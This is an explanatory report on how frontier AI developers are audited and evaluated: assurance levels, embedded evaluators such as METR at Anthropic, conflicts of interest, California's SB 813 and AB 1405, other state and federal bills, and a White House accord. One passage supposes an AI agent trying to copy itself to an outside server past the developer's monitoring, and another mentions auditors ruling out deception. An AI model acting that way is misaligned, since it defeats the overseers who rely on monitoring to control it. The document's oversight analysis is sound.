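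Brundage led the work on *Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January 2026. Its many authors include three people from METR, two each from AIUC and the evaluator Apollo Research, and one each from Transluce and UL Solutions. Brundage and colleagues state that authors don't necessarily endorse every claim and that their employers don't necessarily endorse any. Even so, several of these organizations could seek accreditation under a system their own staff helped design.

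The paper is stricter than AEF-1 on independence. It proposes standard contract terms that would stop developers from shopping for a favorable auditor, and compulsory disclosure of financial relationships. People moving between developers and auditors would have to wait out a cooling-off period. The paper also calls for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that would make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

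Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels, which tell readers how much confidence an audit deserves:

| Level | What it means | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The best of existing practice, relying more on information from the company | Recommended as a baseline for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, and a broader look at the whole company | Near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
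| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions taken for granted, and wider coverage of systems, practices and risks | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | The auditor can rule out deception serious enough to matter | Not yet feasible |

These levels would help buyers because the word "audit" is vague. Surgeons would have known from a label like AAL-1 on PIP's certificates that TÜV Rheinland's auditors had not ruled out deception. A label would only help readers who knew what the number meant, though, and developers will prefer to advertise that they passed an audit without mentioning its level.

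An audit's findings would also expire under stated conditions. If an auditor concluded that a model was safe with certain safeguards, the finding would lapse when the developer changed those safeguards. This suits AI better than a one-year certificate, but someone has to notice the change, and the developer usually knows about it first.

Brundage and colleagues want two kinds of body to check the auditors. Policymakers would create a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" modeled on the PCAOB, with government-approved standards and the power to revoke accreditation. They also ask "the AI evaluation ecosystem" to set up an accreditation program with different tiers and specialties. If that means evaluators accrediting each other, it would resemble the peer evaluation that failed to make UKAS carry out its own checks. They also want AI companies, among others, to help fund studies of audit quality,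 but say the companies should have no say in who does the studies.

### Evaluators at desks inside the company

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. In the passage Gyges quotes, Amodei named METR as an example. The evaluators would verify safety practices, report incidents, and help assess both Anthropic's finished models and how it trains them. Amodei compared them with the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Gyges objects that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has over it. This is the main weakness of the comparison, since a bank can't dismiss its supervisor.

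Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reports that other companies made similar promises. OpenAI published principles for outside assessments that month and announced its first embedded assessments in November. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026), an NPR report, describes both companies as expanding their work with outside evaluators amid questions about the field's science and independence.

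The AI Evaluator Forum answered the promises with an open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). It has over 100 signatories, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and several people who run evaluation organizations. The letter calls for each developer to admit several organizations with different expertise, give them the access that senior staff doing similar work would have, and let them speak to the company's board without anyone filtering what they say.

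METR's work at Anthropic gives a first idea of how such arrangements work. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports Anthropic's October announcement that it had given six METR employees workspace and company equipment. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October, held about 15 interviews, and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing, staff numbers and the use of AI.

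The terms compare with the Forum's letter as follows:

| Question | What the Forum's letter asks for | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | No payment or reward that depends on the findings, and funding that survives an unflattering report | No payment from Anthropic, which supplied free tokens |
| Who may publish? | The evaluator keeps editorial control, and the company can make time-limited redactions only to protect critical interests | METR published its own conclusions, but Anthropic could redact any non-public information |
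| What other business is there? | No other significant commercial business | METR takes no funding from AI companies |
| Who can end it? | Protection against retaliation for unwelcome findings | Anthropic can revoke METR's authority, according to Gyges |

METR does well on money but less well on publication. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Readers can't check much of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

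METR had secured the right to say that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. This is much better than BRE's agreement to leave the worst of Kingspan's results out of its report. The four companies in METR's *Frontier Risk Report* had similar terms. They could approve which non-public evidence METR disclosed but had no editorial control, according to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, a collection of METR's posts.

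Still, a developer shouldn't be the only judge of its own redactions. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the full report to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators. An outside arbiter could also review each redaction and set a date for lifting it, since a training method that is secret today may be common knowledge in a year.

Gyges also thinks METR has too few staff for the job. The assessment took the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time for 11 weeks. That was evidently enough to answer one fairly narrow question, but it would not be enough to verify safety practices across a company that constantly trains new models.

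Apollo Research would make the work more manageable by having the developer state specific safety claims, which the evaluator then tries to verify or disprove. A developer might claim, for example, that its monitoring would catch an agent that tried to copy itself to an outside server. The evaluator could test that directly, and readers would know what a pass meant. But the developer might make only claims it expects the evaluator to verify, so evaluators should be able to add their own. Apollo Research also warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if companies ignore the findings when they make decisions.

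The developer's power to end the arrangement matters most over time. The Forum's letter says evaluators shouldn't accept a reward that depends on their findings, but future access becomes such a reward if a developer invites back only the evaluators whose reports it likes. A fixed term would reduce the pressure to please the developer, if the developer could end it early only for a documented breach of security or confidentiality and had to publish the reason.

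### Consulting firms and Accenture

Large consulting firms could supply more staff than METR and have fewer social ties to AI researchers. Booz Allen, a defense and technology contractor, already evaluates AI systems for clients, according to Curi. But consulting firms often have commercial ties to developers.

Accenture, one of the largest, formed a joint business group with Anthropic in December 2025 and planned to train about 30,000 of its staff to use Claude. It earns fees by helping other companies adopt the model. If it assessed Anthropic's safety practices, it would therefore have a reason to avoid findings that would put those customers off. Under the Forum's letter, a partnership of this size should probably rule Accenture out as an embedded evaluator at Anthropic.

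Good contract terms would only partly help. Anthropic could pay a fixed fee in advance, let Accenture publish without approval except for security redactions, and give up the right to end the contract over an unwelcome finding. Accenture would still have its other business with Anthropic to protect, as Arthur Andersen did with Enron. METR can take an employee with a conflict off an assessment, but Accenture's conflict would involve the whole firm, so it would have to give up either the assessment or much of the partnership.

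## California's 2026 laws on AI auditors and verification organizations

AI evaluators have so far mostly worked under rules they wrote themselves or negotiated with developers. On 9 September 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws that will impose some outside rules. SB 813 lets the state designate evaluators as independent verification organizations (IVOs). AB 1405 requires some AI auditors to register with the state and restricts their ties to clients. *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, a press release from the office of the senator who wrote SB 813, calls that law the first of its kind in the nation, though Connecticut had set up a pilot program for IVOs in May.

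Neither law requires a developer to hire anyone. The Government Operations Agency, which includes the state's technology department, will run both programs:

| | SB 813 | AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Designation as an IVO | Registration as an AI auditor |
| Who needs it | Only those who want the title | Anyone who offers, sells or conducts a "covered AI audit" |
| What the agency examines | Expertise, methods and independence, under criteria it has yet to write | The law requires no check beyond collecting the auditor's information |
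| Main date | Criteria due by 1 January 2028 | Registration compulsory from 1 January 2029 |
| Who receives reports | The agency and the Legislature get a yearly report on the IVO | The client gets a report on each audit |

### What AB 1405 asks of auditors

Under the final text of *AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026), a covered AI audit examines the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI system needs to comply with state law. California already requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework, so checking whether OpenAI follows its framework would probably be a covered audit. Measuring how well one of OpenAI's models finds software flaws probably wouldn't be, because that examines the model and not the company's controls. A test of safeguards might or might not be covered, depending on what OpenAI promises in its framework. An evaluator that charges nothing,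 like METR, would still have to register before doing a covered audit.

To register, an auditor gives the agency its contact details, the laws it audits under, any accreditations it holds, a service description of up to 500 words, and its standard procedure. The procedure must name the standards the auditor applies and explain the basis for any claim that its methods are accurate or valid. Under the law, audit teams should also have the right skills and use widely recognized industry standards where suitable ones exist. But the agency doesn't have to verify any of this before issuing a registration number, so it may not learn that an auditor is incompetent until somebody complains.

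The rules on independence are more specific:

- An auditor may not audit a client if it has a financial, business, employment or other relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. A reasonable fee for the audit doesn't count.
- It may not evaluate its own work, such as a control that it materially designed or operated for the client.
- Nobody may seek, negotiate or accept a job with the client while working on its audit.
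- The auditor may not assign anyone who worked for the client in the previous 12 months and had material responsibility for the subject of the audit.

These rules would have helped with two of the cases that the evaluators' own AEF-1 checklist missed. In a covered audit, METR could not have kept an evaluator on the team assessing Anthropic while that person was discussing a job there. It also could not have assigned a recent OpenAI employee to audit their former area of work, though it could have assigned them to audit another part of the company.

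The rules are weaker once an audit ends. An earlier version of the bill barred auditors from taking a job with a client within 12 months of finishing its audit, but lawmakers dropped this, so an auditor can now approach a client about a job the day after signing the report. In a field this small, a one-year ban might have discouraged people from becoming auditors. Still, an auditor who hopes for a job offer next month has much the same reason to be lenient as one who is already negotiating.

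The auditor's report to the client must cover the results, their basis, and any important gaps in the evidence or access the auditor received. It must also describe, where appropriate, measures that would fix each deficiency. This helps the client, but it could bring the auditor close to consulting. Recommending that fewer employees be able to turn off a monitoring system is an ordinary finding, but an auditor that designs the new access controls in detail and audits them a year later is probably evaluating its own work. The agency can adopt regulations and should use them to distinguish recommending a fix from designing one.

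AB 1405 doesn't require anyone to publish the audit report or send it to the state. The auditor must keep its documentation for ten years, which would help an investigator, but customers may never learn that a developer's audit went badly.

The law treats licensed accountants who follow their profession's standards as meeting its independence rules. It treats them as meeting its reporting rules too if their reports also cover the required subjects. If the agency finds that an accountant in good standing has broken the law, it notifies the state's Board of Accountancy, which investigates. This avoids giving accountants two overlapping sets of rules, but the board may struggle to judge whether an audit of an AI system's safeguards was competent.

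Other auditors can lose their registration for any violation, after written notice and a chance to fix the problem or contest the decision. The agency can also refer them to the attorney general, though the law sets no fine of its own. Anyone can report misconduct through the agency's website, and an auditor may not stop its employees from doing so or punish them for it.

Registration could be expensive. The Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) gives the agency's estimate that an earlier version would cost $5 million to $10 million a year to run. The final law lets the agency charge annual fees up to its reasonable costs. If 100 auditors split $5 million equally, each would pay $50,000. A large accounting firm could easily afford that, but a three-person evaluator might not be able to. The agency could charge small auditors less if the Legislature paid the difference.

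Registered auditors must also put their registration number on all advertising for covered audits. The agency's website will state that registration isn't an endorsement by California, but the law doesn't require the advertisements to say so. Buyers could easily take the number as a sign that the state has checked the auditor's work.

### How an evaluator becomes an IVO

SB 813 is closer to accreditation, because the agency decides whether an applicant is good enough. According to the final text from the California Senate, applicants can include companies, nonprofits and academic institutions. They must submit their qualifications and the benchmarks, metrics and methods they propose to use. When it writes the criteria, the agency must consider whether an IVO can assess an AI system's risks, has enough technical experts, manages its conflicts of interest, and is not controlled by the company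 it assesses.

The company can still choose its IVO and pay it at reasonable market rates, but the law forbids making any payment depend on the result, such as a bonus for a favorable report. As in Gujarat, though, a client can respond to a harsh report by hiring a different IVO the next year.

The agency must also write procedures for suspending or ending a designation. It must consider failures to follow appropriate standards, false statements, conflicts of interest, poor records, cybersecurity lapses, and conduct that casts doubt on an IVO's integrity, objectivity or competence. The first version of the bill also let the state revoke a designation if the evaluator's methods became obsolete or if a model it had certified caused significant harm. The final list includes neither, though the agency could treat obsolete methods as a failure of competence. It should do so explicitly, because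 tests for AI models go out of date quickly.

SB 813 takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the agency has until January 2028 to write the criteria and procedures. The law sets this deadline for the agency, although Kalkar and colleagues describe 2028 as the date by which aspiring IVOs must be designated. An IVO files its first annual report no sooner than 12 months after designation. The report summarizes the IVO's standards and methods and describes changes to its funding or governance that affect its independence. If the agency takes until the deadline, the first reports will arrive in 2029 at the earliest.

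Under SB 813, an IVO doesn't have to audit compliance with state law. An organization that only tests models for dangerous abilities could therefore hold a state designation without AB 1405's rules on job talks and former employees applying to its work. SB 813's criteria on conflicts of interest are much more general. The same agency runs both programs, so it could copy AB 1405's stricter rules into its criteria for IVOs.

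### The commission that lawmakers removed

Until August 2026, SB 813 would also have created a commission to write standards. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) describes the July version of the bill, under which a seven-member California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission would have written two kinds of standard. A minimum compliance standard would have set out how to tell whether an AI system met state law. An advanced safety standard would have been stricter and based on emerging good practice, and IVOs would have specialized in assessing against it. Outside experts could have submitted advanced standards for the commission to evaluate.

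This would have separated standard setting from assessment, though imperfectly. Two members would have come from businesses that develop or use AI, and the committee's amendments reserved another seat for an accountant representing the auditing profession. The other four seats would have gone to academia, civil society, workers and the attorney general.

The California Chamber of Commerce objected that seven people couldn't know enough to set standards for healthcare, finance, transportation and every other field that uses AI. Established standards organizations bring in thousands of specialists. The Chamber also complained that the bill didn't say whether the commission had to follow the state's normal procedures for public comment and judicial review. These were fair criticisms of the commission's design. The Assembly committee suggested having working groups of specialists draft the standards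 and using the normal rulemaking process.

Lawmakers removed the commission instead. The Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade group whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, dates the change to 24 August in a letter sent the next day welcoming it. The amendments also deleted both kinds of standard, stated explicitly that no company has to hire an IVO, and moved the program from the Business and Consumer Services Agency, which oversees the department that licenses accountants, to the Government Operations Agency. The Senate, which had passed an earlier version by 31 votes to 7, approved the amended one by 37 to 0.

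The working groups survived, and they must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. They will help the agency identify standards and write its criteria. California will designate assessors, but no one has the job of adopting a standard for how safe the AI systems they assess should be.

OSHA doesn't write test standards for the laboratories it recognizes either, but it can rely mostly on consensus standards. California's agency has few comparable AI standards to choose from. It could refuse an applicant whose methods were poor, but for each decision it would have to judge an unfamiliar method largely on its own.

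### Whether an IVO can write its own standard

An IVO can write the standard it uses, because SB 813 doesn't require the standard to come from another organization. Applicants state which benchmarks and methods they propose, and the annual report must summarize "the IVO's standards and methodologies".

AB 1405's ban on evaluating one's own work doesn't prevent this either. It covers things the auditor designed, developed, implemented or operated "for the auditee", whereas an organization usually writes a standard for the whole market. AB 1405 directs auditors to use widely recognized industry standards where appropriate ones are available. An auditor could comply by using its own standard if enough of the industry had adopted it, or if no suitable alternative existed.

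AIUC, for example, could apply to become an IVO and propose AIUC-1 as its method, provided that it also qualified as an auditor. It could charge a fixed certification fee. Its insurance is harder to judge, because only certified companies are eligible to buy a policy, so AIUC's income from premiums depends partly on its own findings. The agency could treat the premiums as payment conditional on the result or as income from a separate sale. AIUC also helps clients fix problems before it tests them, which might break AB 1405's rule on self-review if the testing were a covered audit. Most of its testing probably isn't one, since it examines how agents behave and not whether a company complies with California law.

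Banning IVOs from writing standards would exclude many of the people who know how to test AI. The agency could instead require an IVO that uses its own standard to publish the text, let competitors assess against it, and have another IVO repeat a sample of its assessments. SB 813 gives the agency enough discretion over its criteria to impose most of these requirements.

### The sponsor's case

In California, a bill's sponsor is the outside group that proposes it or leads the campaign for it. Fathom sponsored SB 813 and originally had a direct interest in the result. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), Fathom hoped to win designation itself and believed that only a handful of organizations, including Fathom, were likely to qualify.

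Under that first version, the attorney general would have had to designate at least one private organization. Each applicant would have written its own plan for certifying AI, which the attorney general could accept or reject but not modify. A designated organization would also have audited its own independence from industry. Fathom therefore supported a bill under which it might have written a standard, judged developers against it, issued certificates that protected them in court, and reported on its own conflicts of interest. The final law gives designated organizations far less power, but Fathom could still apply if it met the criteria.

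Supporters of IVOs argue that governments are too slow to keep technical rules for AI up to date, while expert private bodies can revise their methods quickly and compete to improve them. The philanthropic group Omidyar Network told the Assembly committee that the state would set goals, such as safety and privacy, and qualified experts would verify whether AI systems met them. Kalkar and colleagues cite a survey by Fathom in which 67% of Americans had a positive impression of IVOs, though the result deserves some caution because Fathom is the idea's main promoter.

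Under Omidyar Network's arrangement, the state would set goals for experts to verify. The August amendments kept the experts but removed the requirement that the state set the goals. A quick, flexible evaluator is more attractive when someone accountable to the public has decided what it should look for.

### Whether a state framework is premature

The Business Software Alliance still opposed the bill after the commission was dropped. It argued that creating official auditors made little sense when California had not decided which uses of AI need an outside audit, and that a state designation could favor some methods too early because the methods are immature. It also objected that the bill set no minimum experience for IVOs and didn't require accreditation or independent validation of their methods. The group wanted California to rely on national and international standards instead.

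The trade group also objected to a clause on lawsuits. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit under a standard "identified" through SB 813 is relevant evidence, but not conclusive. The law doesn't specify who identifies such a standard or how. The trade group warned that companies might feel forced to buy voluntary audits in case a jury later asked why they hadn't.

The group's members would pay for many of these audits, so they have an obvious reason to resist them, though one member, the accounting firm EY, might also sell them. Their criticism of the qualifications is still largely correct. Buyers and courts may trust an IVO because California chose it, and the law leaves almost every detail of that choice to an agency that has never done this before. The concern about immature methods also has support outside industry. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals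 for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) says it is notoriously difficult to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to measure.

The argument that California should first decide what to audit is weaker, because lawmakers had already tried that. The Assembly committee lists a series of bills that at some stage would have required independent audits of frontier developers, companion chatbots, or AI used in healthcare and other important decisions. By July 2026 none had become law with the audit requirement intact. Business groups opposing an earlier version of AB 1405 complained that AI auditing was "virtually non-existent" and lacked standards for auditors' conduct. California will never have audit requirements or auditor qualifications if each must wait for the other.

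Starting with the auditors is therefore reasonable, and the long deadlines leave time for methods to improve. A better version would have made accreditation or proof of past work a minimum requirement for designation, as the trade group itself suggested. The agency can still set that minimum, though accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 audits alone shouldn't be enough for an IVO that tests models.

### What other states and Congress are doing

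Kalkar and colleagues compare California's laws with similar measures elsewhere. The main differences are who must undergo an assessment, who approves the assessors, and what they check:

| Measure | Status | Who must be assessed | Who approves assessors | What they check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Law, September 2026 | Nobody | Government Operations Agency | Risks, using methods the IVO proposes |
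| Illinois SB 315 | Law, July 2026 | Large frontier developers, yearly from 2028 | Nobody | Compliance with the law and the developer's own framework |
| Connecticut's pilot | Law, May 2026 | Nobody | Department of Consumer Protection, for up to five IVOs | Risks and harms, against standards the state sets |
| Ohio HB 628 | Introduced December 2025 | Nobody | Attorney general | Risks the IVO chooses |
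| Great American AI Act | Federal discussion draft, June 2026 | Large frontier developers, twice a year | Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Compliance with the act, and whether the developer's safety framework is adequate |
| FRONTIER AI Act | Introduced in Congress, July 2026 | Very large frontier developers, twice a year | Department of Commerce | Whether the developer is mitigating catastrophic risks |

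Illinois's SB 315 takes almost the opposite approach to California's by requiring frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to be audited. Developers must give auditors all the material reasonably necessary for the audit. The attorney general and the state's emergency management agency can see the full report, and the developer must publish a summary. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill.

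In Illinois, the developer picks its auditor without state approval, and a regulator may discover a poor choice only after reading the report. The law requires auditors to be competent, financially independent of the developer, and to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". That phrase is familiar in accounting but doesn't yet mean much for frontier AI. The developer also writes the safety framework it must follow, so a company with a modest framework could pass by doing what it promised.

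The Illinois and California laws would complement each other well, although neither provides for using them together. Illinois could ask for auditors with a California designation once California has designated some, and California's IVOs would then have clients that could not opt out of audits.

Connecticut's pilot comes closest to separating the roles, because the state sets the standards and private IVOs apply them. It will be small, but it could show whether a state can write standards that evaluators can use. Ohio's bill would give evaluators the most freedom, since an IVO could choose which risks to assess and how. Like the first version of SB 813, it would let the state revoke the license of an IVO whose methods had become obsolete.

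Both federal measures would require assessments. *The Great American AI Act* (2026), a draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would also override some state laws on AI. If Congress passed it, federal licenses might make California's criteria for IVOs less useful around the time the state finished them.

A June 2026 proposal from Anthropic, quoted by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, goes further than the laws California enacted. Developers of the most advanced models would have to engage an independent evaluator with no financial interest in the developer. The evaluator would see the developer's unredacted risk report and publish a review of it. Anthropic also suggested licensing evaluators and paying them from pooled funds.

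### A federal center with three jobs

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the US government's AI testing center, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology. In May 2026 several leading developers agreed to give it access to their frontier models before release, according to EY.

The Great American AI Act would have CAISI write guidelines and voluntary standards for evaluating AI systems and test American and foreign models itself. CAISI would also license IVOs, set their conflict-of-interest rules, review their results and discipline them.

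CAISI wouldn't have the same conflict of interest as AIUC or UL Solutions, because it wouldn't be selling certificates. Medicare's agency is a good precedent for combining these jobs. It sets minimum conditions for hospitals, approves their accreditors and checks the accreditors' work. CAISI could similarly check IVOs by retesting some of the models they assessed. Its testers could also tell a good method from a bad one, which UKAS's reviewers often could not do.

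The difficulty comes when CAISI and an IVO disagree. Suppose CAISI tests a model before release and finds no serious danger, and two months later an IVO finds that the same model can help attack a power grid. CAISI would have to review a report that made its work look careless, and it could suspend the license of the IVO that wrote it. Even if CAISI behaved perfectly, an IVO might hesitate to contradict it. The British government gave a similar reason for refusing to let its construction regulator certify products.

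CAISI would add to this problem by writing the methods. Its standards would be voluntary, but an IVO would feel safest using the methods of the body that licenses it. If one of those methods missed a danger, every IVO might miss it too. The license rules could reduce this risk by requiring each IVO to do some testing with its own methods.

CAISI also has to keep developers cooperative because they give it access to unreleased models voluntarily. That could make it reluctant to discipline an IVO that a major developer liked. Its independence from politicians is doubtful too, because it reportedly has no permanent leader.

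The simplest remedy would be to leave methods and testing with CAISI and give licensing to another body. The FRONTIER AI Act partly does this by assigning licensing to the Commerce Department and asking CAISI to develop evaluation frameworks and standards. But CAISI is part of that department, so there would be little separation if the department delegated licensing to it. An IVO that lost its license should at least be able to appeal to people who neither work for CAISI nor report to its director.

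### The White House accord

None of these measures will be ready for the audits that the largest developers have promised to begin soon. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord at the White House. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that the companies are to monitor the risks of their models, set up controls, and bring in outside auditors or evaluators to assess whether the controls work. Internal teams are then to address the risks, and an independent board committee is to oversee the findings and the response.

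The accord's deadline for hiring auditors is 31 December, and according to Stan, the companies then have dates in January for control standards and board reviews. So they will apparently choose auditors before settling the standards for the controls those auditors will examine. This may not matter if the auditors help point out gaps in the standards. But an auditor that helps write a company's controls will later judge its own work, which AB 1405 will forbid in covered audits from 2029.

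Desai, the chief executive of the audit firm Schellman, objects that the accord doesn't specify who is qualified to do the assessments, what independence requires, or how to handle conflicts of interest. One developer could keep its promise with a demanding assessment and another with a narrow review by a firm that had helped design its controls, and customers might not notice the difference. She wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial relationships before work begins, published methods, and independent checks on the quality of assessors' work. She also wants reports to state which risks the assessor didn't examine.

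The article discloses that Schellman sells accredited AI audits, so the company would probably benefit from rules that favor accredited firms. An evaluator like METR might be better at testing a frontier model but lack the accreditation. Desai partly acknowledges this, writing that technical evaluators and assurance professionals both have necessary skills and that neither group is automatically qualified to assess everything. Schellman's commercial interest doesn't weaken her criticism of the accord, because a promise to hire an independent auditor is hard to break when nobody has defined "independent".

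The accord is also hard to enforce. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering making the commitments binding regulation. Without waiting for that, each company could publish its auditor's name, the fee, the scope of the work, and any other business between them as soon as it signs the contract. Outsiders could then judge the auditor's independence before seeing its conclusions.
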